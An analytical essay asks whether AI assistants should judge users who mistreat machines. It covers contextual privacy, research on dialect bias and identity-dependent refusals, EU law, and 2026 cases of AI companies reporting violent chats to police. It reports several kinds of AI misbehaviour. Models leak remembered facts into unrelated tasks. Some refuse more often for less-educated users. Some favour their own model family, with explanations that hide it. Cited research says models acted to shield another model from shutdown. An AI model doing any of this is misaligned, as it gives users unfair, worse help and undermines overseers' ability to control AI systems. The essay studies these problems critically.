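When an assistant asks a man whether his neighbour knows about the sedative, the question takes a few seconds of his time and may embarrass him. The assistant would harm him much more by saving a note about him, giving him a worse answer or prompting a visit from the police. Even a correct judgement has a drawback, because an assistant can usually reach one only by using things people told it for other reasons.

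### Using a remark from another chat

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that suit the setting it came from. This differs from the common view of privacy as secrecy, or as control over who knows what. If a patient tells her doctor that she drinks heavily, he respects her privacy by telling a liver specialist but violates it by telling her employer, even though she has already shared the secret.

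In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum lists five things to check: who the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes, such as in confidence or for sale. Every setting has expectations about all five, and changing one can break those expectations. That isn't always wrong, so the next step is to ask who gains and loses from the change, and whether it serves the purpose of the setting.

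Suppose a man complaining about his street tells his assistant in March that he kicks delivery robots. In August he asks the same assistant to help him appeal against a parking fine. It remembers the remark, doubts his account and writes him a half-hearted letter. The obvious defence is that he told the assistant himself and nobody else has found out.

But the assistant took a remark he had made as small talk and used it as a character reference. A doctor who also helps a housing charity choose its tenants would be wrong to use what her patients tell her when making those choices, even though she is the same person in both jobs. An assistant has far more jobs than she does, so it is little reassurance that the same assistant was involved each time.

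Remembering what users say can be consistent with contextual integrity. A user who mentioned a nut allergy in March will be glad if the recipes he gets in August leave out nuts. That use of his remark benefits him. Using what he says as grounds for suspicion would at best protect somebody he might hurt, so it needs a better justification than convenience.

Models have had trouble keeping information from one setting out of another. CIMemories, a 2025 test by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, gave models more than 100 remembered facts about each of several invented users, then set tasks for which only some of those facts were appropriate. As the number of tasks grew from 1 to 40, the share of facts that OpenAI's GPT-5 had revealed inappropriately rose from 0.1% to 9.6%. Newer models may do better. The test also looked only for facts that appeared in the models' writing, and it would be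 harder to detect a fact that made an assistant less helpful without being mentioned.

Claude's users can edit or delete what it remembers, and ChatGPT's users can at least see a summary. These controls work best for facts. A man who finds "kicks delivery robots" among his saved memories may leave it there because it's true and seems harmless. To protect himself, he would need to see what the assistant had concluded from it, and neither company says it shows users such conclusions.

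### What people would stop saying

People who think someone is judging them tend to hold back, even when they have done nothing wrong. In 2016 the legal scholar Jon Penney reported that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how much internet traffic the American government was monitoring. Reading these articles was legal, and nobody had threatened the readers.

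If assistants judged character, people who vent would have the most obvious reason to hold back. Someone who rages at a chatbot about his boss may be doing it so that he doesn't rage at his boss. Novelists would have to wonder whether writing a convincing torturer would count against them, and many might tone the character down. Safety testers threaten and insult assistants to find faults before other people do. If an assistant responded more cautiously to them because of this, their tests wouldn't show how it treats ordinary users.

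It is hard to say how much more careful such judgements would make users. Companies already scan chats for signs of violence, and people still tell assistants about their worst moods, so perhaps most users don't know about the scans or don't care. But these scans give only people who write about violence a reason to be careful, and judging character from rudeness would give everyone with a bad temper a reason too.

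Such judgements could also lead to strangers reading more private chats. At OpenAI, trained staff assess conversations that automated systems flag, because those systems can miss intent and nuance. The company limits what the reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality, and users can appeal against its decisions. These protections are sensible, but if swearing led to a review, a stranger could still read private details about an innocent user, such as those of his divorce.

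### Whose rudeness gets noticed

Machines can wrongly classify some people's ordinary speech as rude. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues examined several collections of tweets that researchers were using to train hate-speech detectors. The people who labelled the tweets had marked those in African American English as offensive more often, and the detectors learned to do the same. They were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. When the researchers told labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the labellers called fewer tweets offensive.

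Those detectors reacted largely to words, and today's assistants are much better at telling an insult from a joke between friends. But understanding a dialect doesn't prevent prejudice against its speakers. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models, including GPT-4, pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked what the writers were like. The models associated the African American English writers with worse traits and less prestigious jobs.

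The researchers also asked the models to decide imaginary criminal cases in which the only evidence was a statement by the defendant that was unrelated to the crime. The models convicted 69% of the speakers of African American English and 62% of the others. In a murder case, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 28% of the speakers of African American English and 23% of the others.

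The newer models gave mostly complimentary answers when asked directly about African Americans. Training on human feedback had taught them to avoid openly racist remarks but hadn't removed the prejudice about dialect. A company that checked its assistant only by asking it about different groups could therefore miss that prejudice.

Newer research suggests that assistants also adjust their answers to whoever they think is asking:

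- Matthew Kearney, Reuben Binns and Yarin Gal (2025) put questions about medicine, law, politics, benefits and pay to models in wording that hinted at the writer's identity. Race, sex and age all affected the answers. For the same symptoms, models applied different standards of care to people of different ethnicities.
- Vera Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025) found that models guessed users' backgrounds from stereotypical hints. For some groups the guess persisted even after the user had stated a different background.
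- Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues added short biographies of the user to questions, in research first released in 2024. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of the questions when the user was a less educated non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

None of this research measured whether models judge some groups to be crueller, and the models in the last study are long out of date. But the second result is still worrying, because if a model can ignore what someone says about his own background, it might also ignore a misjudged user's explanation that he was joking about the robots.

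Being misunderstood can also make people ruder. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five companies' speech recognition systems and found that they got an average of 35% of words wrong for Black speakers, compared with 19% for white speakers. People whose voice assistants mishear them more often have more reason to swear. If the assistant responded to swearing by giving them even worse help, they would probably swear more.

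Politeness varies between languages too. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka pointed out in 1985 that a bare command can be a friendly way to ask for something in Polish, while English speakers usually turn the request into a question. A Pole who carries the habit into English may sound curt to an assistant without meaning to be rude.

Some conditions produce speech that sounds abusive. A minority of people with Tourette syndrome shout obscenities involuntarily, which a voice assistant would pick up. Some people who lose most of their speech after a stroke can still swear fluently, because swearing seems to depend partly on different areas of the brain. Frontotemporal dementia can make a gentle person crude. To be judged fairly, these users would have to disclose a medical condition.

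A person in distress who screams at an assistant may need help more urgently than anyone else using it, which is presumably why Claude won't end a chat with a user who seems at risk. Children test limits, as the ones who punched the robot in the Japanese mall did, and an assistant often doesn't detect that a user is a child. If it saved a note about a 13-year-old's cruelty, that note would be a poor guide to his character at 19.

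The best reply to the charge of unfairness is that people are biased too, and an assistant is easier to test. A company can send its assistant the same complaint in ten dialects and compare the answers, which nobody can do with a waiter. It can also tell the assistant to ignore tone and look only for enjoyment of a machine's distress. That would help many of the people described here, since their swearing doesn't suggest enjoyment. It would help less with dialect prejudice, because the models in Hofmann's research gave worse judgements of people who had said nothing rude.

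### What European law forbids

The European Union has the most detailed rules on machines that judge people. Article 5 of its AI Act bans a few uses of AI, including social scoring and some predictions of crime. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The social scoring ban applies under three conditions. Someone must supply or use an AI system. The system must evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted characteristics. The result must lead to people being treated worse, either in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did.

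The European Commission interprets these terms broadly in guidelines published in February 2025. A label can count as a score, and social behaviour includes how people behave when using a service. Treating someone worse than others can be enough, even if it does them no particular harm. The ban covers private companies as well as governments. In one of the Commission's examples of forbidden scoring, a tax authority uses people's social habits to choose whose returns to inspect. In another, a town blacklists residents as less trustworthy for reasons such as returning library books late.

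Article 5 also bans using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on their personality traits. The Commission justifies the ban by saying that people should be judged on what they have actually done. The ban doesn't cover systems that help a human assess somebody's involvement in a crime using objective, verifiable facts. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, points out that the ban leaves other kinds of crime prediction legal.

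The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies more widely. Article 4(4) defines profiling to include automated assessments of a person's reliability or behaviour. An assistant that assessed a user's kindness from his chats would almost certainly be profiling him. That isn't illegal in itself, but the company would need a legal basis for it, would have to be open about it, and couldn't freely use data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. This last rule, purpose limitation, is the part of the law closest to contextual integrity.

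Article 22 adds a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means, including profiling, if it has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, another law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. A company relying on a contract or consent must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

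Calling a judgement a score rather than a decision doesn't avoid the rule. FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimated how likely people were to repay loans. The EU's highest court held that producing the estimate could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. In a later case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to meaningful information about how such a decision was made.

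### Would the law notice a silent change?

Suppose the robot kicker lives in Lyon, and the assistant asks why the dog needs a sedative just after he has boasted about kicking robots. The law probably does little to restrict this. The assistant may have profiled him, but one extra question doesn't affect him significantly, and a judgement based on a single chat isn't an evaluation over a period of time.

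A saved label is riskier for the company. If the assistant marked him as hostile, kept adding to the evidence, and put less effort into his tax return six months later, it would come close to the Commission's description of social scoring. It would have classified him over time by his behaviour and treated him worse in an apparently unrelated matter. The company could argue that all his chats share a single context because they belong to one service. That argument seems weak when the service covers everything from recipes to divorce, but it has not been tested in court.

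The company would have a better defence if it said it was protecting people. The Commission accepts that online platforms may profile users for safety, provided that they use relevant data and don't punish misbehaviour disproportionately. A threat to shoot someone is clearly relevant. Insulting a chatbot is irrelevant to a tax return, and it is such a weak sign of danger that the company would struggle to show that it is relevant to safety.

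The ban on predicting crime fits less well. If the assistant withheld the dose because it decided that a man who kicked a robot was the sort who poisons dogs, it would be predicting a crime from his character. But it is unclear whether a general-purpose assistant's passing guess is the kind of risk assessment the Act bans. The ban also might not apply if he had complained about his neighbour's barking dog, because the prediction would no longer depend solely on his personality.

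Article 22 probably wouldn't protect him if the assistant explained a tax form slightly less well, because the effect is too small. It might protect him if the assistant stopped helping with job applications, or if software closed an account he relied on for work and no human meaningfully reviewed the decision.

His biggest difficulty would be finding out that he had been judged. The EU's highest court held in 2017, in a case about an examiner's comments on an exam script, that opinions about a person can be his personal data. A saved note calling him cruel would therefore probably be his data too, and he could ask to see it and try to have it corrected. But an assistant might keep no note and instead reread his old chats, then give him a more guarded and poorer answer. That would be harder for him to detect, and he would have no note to request or correct.

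These bans also have little record of enforcement. The one on social scoring took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August, but FPF knew of no action under it when it published its analysis. In May 2026 the EU's institutions agreed on amendments to the AI Act, and the European Parliament adopted its position on them on 16 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* lists the main subjects as AI literacy, conformity assessment, test environments (sandboxes) and duties for high-risk systems, so the amendments seem to leave both bans unchanged.

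Article 22 has been more contested. The European Commission proposed making automated decisions easier, which AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, described as a move away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also objected to a proposal to define research more broadly and let companies reuse personal data for it more freely. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the member states' compromise text has since dropped both the weaker Article 22 and the broader definition of research. Unless a final deal brings the change back, Article 22 will stay as it is.

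### Two chats about violence

Two cases from 2026 show what acting on suspected danger involves. Both concerned what people had written about violence, not how they had treated machines.

On 26 September a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring picked up the messages, and that a team of people reviewed them and reported them to the police. Deputies arrested her at home, and by 30 September she faced a felony charge of making a written threat. The sheriff said she later explained that she used AI like a "diary".

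Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, so the report was within its published terms. But people writing in a diary don't expect terms to apply. Nobody outside the case can tell whether she meant what she wrote, and the reviewers probably couldn't either. If she did, the report may have saved lives. If she was only venting, she faces a criminal trial over words she thought nobody would read.

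In the other case, by contrast, OpenAI didn't tell the police when it banned the account of the future Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025. The attacker allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 the following February, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explained in a letter to a Canadian minister that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company's rules then required for a referral.

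The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI discovered a second account only after the police had released the attacker's name. The company has since loosened its rules, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before it can refer them to the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the banned account today.

British Columbia is suing OpenAI. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that, according to the province, one phone call to the police could have prevented the killings. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province also alleges the company's leaders rejected their own staff's recommendation to notify the police. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

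OpenAI had reason to be cautious, because a police interrogation can be very distressing for someone who has done nothing. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, told The New York Times that the company was also reluctant to hand over evidence that might make its product look bad. Marple thinks the police should decide which threats are credible and wants chatbot companies to file reports on suspicious activity, as banks do. Sean Zadig, who runs security at Yahoo, fears that a legal duty to report would turn companies into agents of the state and make their investigations unconstitutional searches.

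### The people nobody warned

All these harms fall on users, but ignoring a warning can do far greater harm. A murder victim can't complain, as a user who gets a cold answer or loses his account can. Someone who takes this seriously might accept insulting and inconveniencing a great many users, and even some wrongful police visits, to prevent one shooting.

American law has reflected part of this argument for half a century. In 1969 a student told his psychologist at the University of California that he meant to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified. The campus police questioned him and let him go, and nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Two months later he killed her. In 1976 California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people their patients seriously threaten, even though this means breaking a confidence.

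A woman has now made a similar complaint against an AI company, suing OpenAI over a stalker who used ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, the company had deactivated the man's account, and a safety team reviewed it the next day. His chats named people he was targeting, and one was titled "Violence list expansion". She alleges that OpenAI knew he was dangerous but neither warned those people nor suspended his access.

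If that is true, it is hard to see how privacy could have justified saying nothing. The same goes for the Tarasoff case. But in both cases, the warning came from what the man said about particular people, and nobody needed to assess his character or ask how he treated machines.

The argument is more awkward when nobody has stated a plan. Suppose a preventable killing is a thousand times as bad as a needless police visit, and a visit always prevents the killing. The police should then visit anyone with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing somebody. If 1 user in 1,000 would kill somebody, and insulting a chatbot doubled the odds, the police would have to visit everyone who insulted one, which could be a third of all users. They couldn't, and trying would leave them less time for people who had named a victim. Mike German, a former FBI agent, made a similar point to The New York Times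 about reports that aren't timely, relevant and actionable.

Warnings may also discourage the disclosures they depend on. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims had increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is only one study, and people may not confide in chatbots as they do in therapists. Still, if users learned that an assistant judged them for bad temper, some might stop telling it things that are real cause for concern.

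The concern for victims best supports precautions that burden users little. If an assistant asks one more question about a dog sedative, it will annoy a few owners but might save a dog. The assistant can ask without saving a judgement of anyone's character, and if it asks everyone who wants the dose, it doesn't single out a user who has kicked a robot.

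## Would an AI be a fair judge of people who mistreat machines?

If an assistant became warier of a man because he kicks delivery robots, he could object that the assistant was biased in the robots' favor because it is a machine too. Human judges have to step aside when a close relative is a party to the case, even if they are sure they could be fair.

His objection assumes that an assistant would weigh harm to machines more heavily than equal harm to other things. Such an assistant would judge a man who did £500 of damage to a delivery robot more harshly than one who did the same damage to a parked car, and perhaps more harshly than one who kicked a dog. If its opinion of people also affected how well it helped them, they would have to be deferential to machines to get good service, whether or not they thought machines deserved it. That would demand much more of users than Anthropic's ban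 on needless cruelty to its models, which they can obey just by not tormenting Claude.

An AI assistant resembles some mistreated machines more than others. A delivery robot is a box with wheels, cameras and navigation software, and arguably has more in common with a car than with Claude. The worry about fairness is more serious when the mistreated machine is another chatbot or agent, and most serious when it is a copy of the assistant itself.

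### A taste for machine prose

The best-known evidence that language models favour their own kind is about writing. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave five models pairs of texts describing the same thing, one written by a person and the other by a model. The texts described 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The models had to recommend one item from each pair, and they saw every pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whatever comes first.

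When GPT-4 wrote the AI version, the models chose it for 89% of products, 78% of papers and 70% of films. People who didn't know which version was which chose it 36%, 61% and 58% of the time. With GPT-3.5's texts, the gap was smaller for papers and disappeared for films, where the models chose the AI version 56% of the time and people chose it 57% of the time.

The human comparison is weak because it relied on only 13 research assistants, about six for each kind of text. The models are also old, and nobody told them which texts a machine had written, so they may have just liked the style. Preferring a polished product advertisement is also very different from siding with a robot against a man who kicked it.

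*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026) used the same data to test whether each model especially preferred its own writing. The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points after adjusting for how popular each model's texts were with all the models and how much each model favored AI writing in general. The margin of error included zero, and the data would almost certainly have revealed a preference of 5 points. Job applications may be different, as researchers at the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026) found that models screening résumés may prefer those written by the same model.

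A preference for machine-written prose could still make an assistant unfair in a dispute. Suppose a customer and a company's AI agent each describe how their conversation turned nasty, and an assistant has to decide whom to believe. The agent's account would be in the style models tend to prefer, and the customer's probably wouldn't be, unless he had an assistant write it for him. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of such help a "gate tax" on people who want to avoid discrimination. If assistants also expected deference, people would have to be polite to machines as well to avoid discrimination.

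### Do models look after each other?

How models treat other models is more relevant than what they like to read. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, put five recent models into simulated workplaces with other AI agents and measured how often the models comforted or helped those agents. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were kinder on average to models from their own families, while Grok 4.3 was less kind to other Groks.

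In one of the workplaces, the researchers changed the name Claude saw for the other agent. Claude gave resources to the other agent 51% of the time when it was GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude, but only 15% of the time when it was Claude labelled as GPT-5.5. The agent's actual model made no significant difference. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which a model switched its favouritism to match when told it was a different model. So an assistant's sympathy for a mistreated chatbot might depend on whether the user mentioned the chatbot's name.

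Cassel and colleagues also cite research in which all eight models tested acted to protect another model from being shut down. But their own study can't show whether models favour machines over people, because every recipient in it was an AI. They mention contrary evidence from a 2024 study by Xie and others, in which most models playing trust games sent less money to AIs than to humans. The models in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, a study of bargaining over a sum of money, also differed in how they responded to human and AI opponents.

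A model might also rank a machine above an animal for reasons unrelated to kinship. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) tentatively concludes that models care less than people do about species itself and more about mental capacity. By that standard, a chatbot that can discuss philosophy might seem to matter more than a dog, even though we know that the dog can suffer and don't know whether the chatbot can. Claude seems to reason partly this way about other models. When Cassel and colleagues asked it to design potentially distressing experiments on 66 models, it voiced more concern about the larger ones.

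Concern for property could have the same effect. In *HarvestBench* (2026), nine models had to decide whether to drive over animals or accept a loss to avoid them. GPT-5.6 Terra ran over 0.4% of the animals, and the much older GPT-4o mini ran over 98.8%. The models ran over wild animals more often than farm animals, which suggests that they were protecting property. A model like that might condemn the man who kicks a delivery robot for damaging something expensive, and it would judge someone who dented a van just as harshly.

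### Saying please, just in case

Some people already half expect AI to hold their behavior against them. Future, the publisher of TechRadar, surveyed more than 1,000 people in December 2024. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports that about 70% were polite to AI, and 12% of all respondents said they were polite because they feared the consequences after a robot uprising. EnterpriseAM's *Why we're polite to an AI that doesn't care* gives this group as 18% of polite users, which is roughly the same number of people. The other 82% of polite users said it simply felt polite.

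It's hard to know how many of the 12% were joking. Talker Research polled 2,000 Americans without making them choose between fear and manners, and 39% thought our past behaviour towards AI would one day be taken into account somehow.

Some people are polite to AI for reasons other than fear. In another poll of 2,000 American office workers who use AI, 86% said "please" and "thank you" to it, according to Scripps News' *Most office workers say please and thank you to AI*. One respondent thought that "please" got better answers. Another worried about becoming rude in general, because "it might carry over".

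People have also started asking ChatGPT to judge them. Firstpost's *How overworked is your ChatGPT?* describes a craze for typing "Create an image of how I treat you" and posting the result. Some pictures showed exhausted chatbots under piles of paperwork, and others showed chatbots chained to computers. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, so a picture might reflect something the user did. But users who type that prompt are practically asking for a story about a mistreated servant, so a picture of chains is poor evidence that ChatGPT has formed any opinion of the user.

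These beliefs are mostly harmless as long as they are wrong. If assistants did give worse help to people who had been rude to machines, the people who say "please" as insurance would be right to do so, and everyone else would have a reason to copy them, including people who think it's silly to be polite to software.

### Courtesy for the human's sake

One argument for treating machines courteously doesn't depend on machines keeping a record of how people treat them. Regev's (2026) essay in the magazine Noema, *Does Claude Feel The Whip?*, begins with BadClaude, a program that lets people crack an animated whip across Claude's window. Each crack interrupts Claude and orders it to work faster. The developer jokingly promised a feature that would count the lashes, so that robots would know where to take revenge. Regev laughed at a video of the program, then found it disturbing out of concern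 for the people using the whip.

Kant claimed that cruelty to animals hardens people, and the argument applies this claim to chatbots. Regev thinks people are "notoriously bad at compartmentalizing behaviors", citing children who learn to swear at school and then do it in front of their parents. Regev accepts that violent video games haven't produced a generation of killers, but argues that chatbots are different because people have a rapport with them. A character in *Grand Theft Auto* is part of the background, whereas people ask Claude to help with apologies and tell it their secrets.

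Love of All Wisdom's *Should we be polite to AIs* (2026) adds that a game player acts a part in a made-up world, while someone who asks Claude a question speaks as himself about the real one. This is a good reason not to rely too much on research about games, but it doesn't show that rudeness to chatbots spreads. Burton and Gaskin's survey of college students found no sign that it did. Regev also cites Jeffrey Dahmer's cruelty to a dog, the kind of example Patterson-Kane and Piper object to.

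Even if Regev is right, an assistant shouldn't necessarily punish rudeness. If courtesy is valuable because it keeps people considerate, it matters why they are courteous. A man who says "please" to get a better letter to his landlord is practising how to get what he wants, and may be as rude as ever to anyone he needs nothing from.

### Human judges have a side too

One reply to the charge of partiality is that disqualifying every judge who favours their own group would leave nobody to judge. Human judges are human, like the victims in murder trials, and nobody thinks this disqualifies them from trying murderers. People certainly favour their own groups. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko et al., 2024) describes this tendency as deeply rooted in human psychology and reports similar patterns in many of the 77 models tested.

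A human judge in a murder trial is the same kind of being as both the defendant and the victim. An AI assistant judging someone who kicked a robot resembles only the robot. The closer parallel is a human judging a man who beat his dog, because that judge also resembles only one party, the accused. People have historically been lenient about harm to animals, and that leniency may also be partiality. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) notes that people routinely exclude AIs from moral consideration, though they express some concern for them. So when the victim is a machine, human and AI judges may each favour their own kind.

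According to the University of Zurich's *LLM judgement*, Giovanni Spitale, a researcher at the university, thinks language models should be "useful assistants, but never judges". Spitale worries about hidden bias in how models evaluate information. But bias in favour of machines, like prejudice about dialect, is easier to test for in a model than in a person.

### Swapping the victim

Researchers have long looked for discrimination by sending employers identical applications under different names. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* describes a version for AI in which researchers changed only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts. A test for partiality towards machines could change only the victim:

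1. **Write the stories.** In each one, a man torments something for fun, it shows distress, and he laughs. The victim is a delivery robot, a chatbot, a dog, a car or a video game character. Nobody can kick a chatbot and a car doesn't plead, so the researchers would need one set of stories about physical damage and another about verbal abuse. Within each set, the cost of any damage and what the man believes about the victim's feelings should stay the same.
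2. **Collect ratings.** The model reads one story per chat and rates the man's kindness and trustworthiness. People rate him after reading the same stories.
3. **Measure the help.** In separate chats, a user tells one of the stories about himself and then asks for something unrelated, such as a letter appealing against a parking fine. Graders who haven't seen the story score the letter.

Each victim helps to rule out a different explanation. If the model judges the man who damages a car just as harshly, it probably cares about property. If it judges the man who torments a game character just as harshly, it is probably reacting to any description of distress. The case of the dog shows whether the model values a machine more than a creature that can suffer.

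The researchers should compare gaps between ratings rather than the ratings themselves, because a model may be harsher or kinder than people about everyone. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), for example, models generally rated people's moral character more favorably than human participants did. Suppose that on a scale where 10 is the worst character, people give the man who damages a car 4 and the man who damages a robot 5, while the model gives them 3 and 6. People rate the man who damages the robot one point worse than the man who damages the car, and the model rates him three points worse, so the model's gap is two points larger.

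Ratings alone might not reveal the problem, since a model may not mention what influenced it. In the experiment with swapped names, Claude usually cited efficiency when it shared with an agent labelled as Claude, and the need to focus on its own task when it refused other agents. Its visible explanations rarely mentioned who the other agent was.

A former trial lawyer tried something like the third step in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Does your AI perform badly because you, you specifically, are…*. He opened five chats with Claude Opus 4.6 by posing as a man sentenced for seriously assaulting his wife, showing a different level of remorse in each. He then asked for a letter telling the court that he would miss a court date because of a dentist's appointment. A good lawyer would refuse to write it, because the letter would make the client look bad and missing the date could get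 him arrested.

Claude warned all five versions of the man. It withheld the letter from the most remorseful versions and offered them better options, but it wrote the letter for the two who showed no remorse, and the letter for the less sorry of those two was short and bad. Each version had only one chat, so this could easily be chance. Claude may also have guessed that an unrepentant man wouldn't listen to advice. The lawyer wants assistants to follow the "cab rank rule", under which English barristers must take any suitable case, however unpleasant the client.

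Nobody appears to have run the full test with machines among the victims. *Speciesism in AI* comes close by comparing how models and people value humans and animals. Human ratings of people who abuse robots already exist. *MoralityGym* (2026), a set of moral tests for AI, draws on human studies to rank harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals and then harm to artificial agents and robots. A model that rated harming a robot as worse than harming a dog would depart from that order.

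Smaller departures would be harder to interpret. If a model judged robot kickers more harshly than people do, the model might be biased toward robots, or people might be too lenient. The parking letter avoids this problem because even someone who thinks kicking robots reveals a cruel character has no reason to want the man's appeal written badly. If the letters got worse only when the victim was a machine, the assistant would be treating him unfairly.
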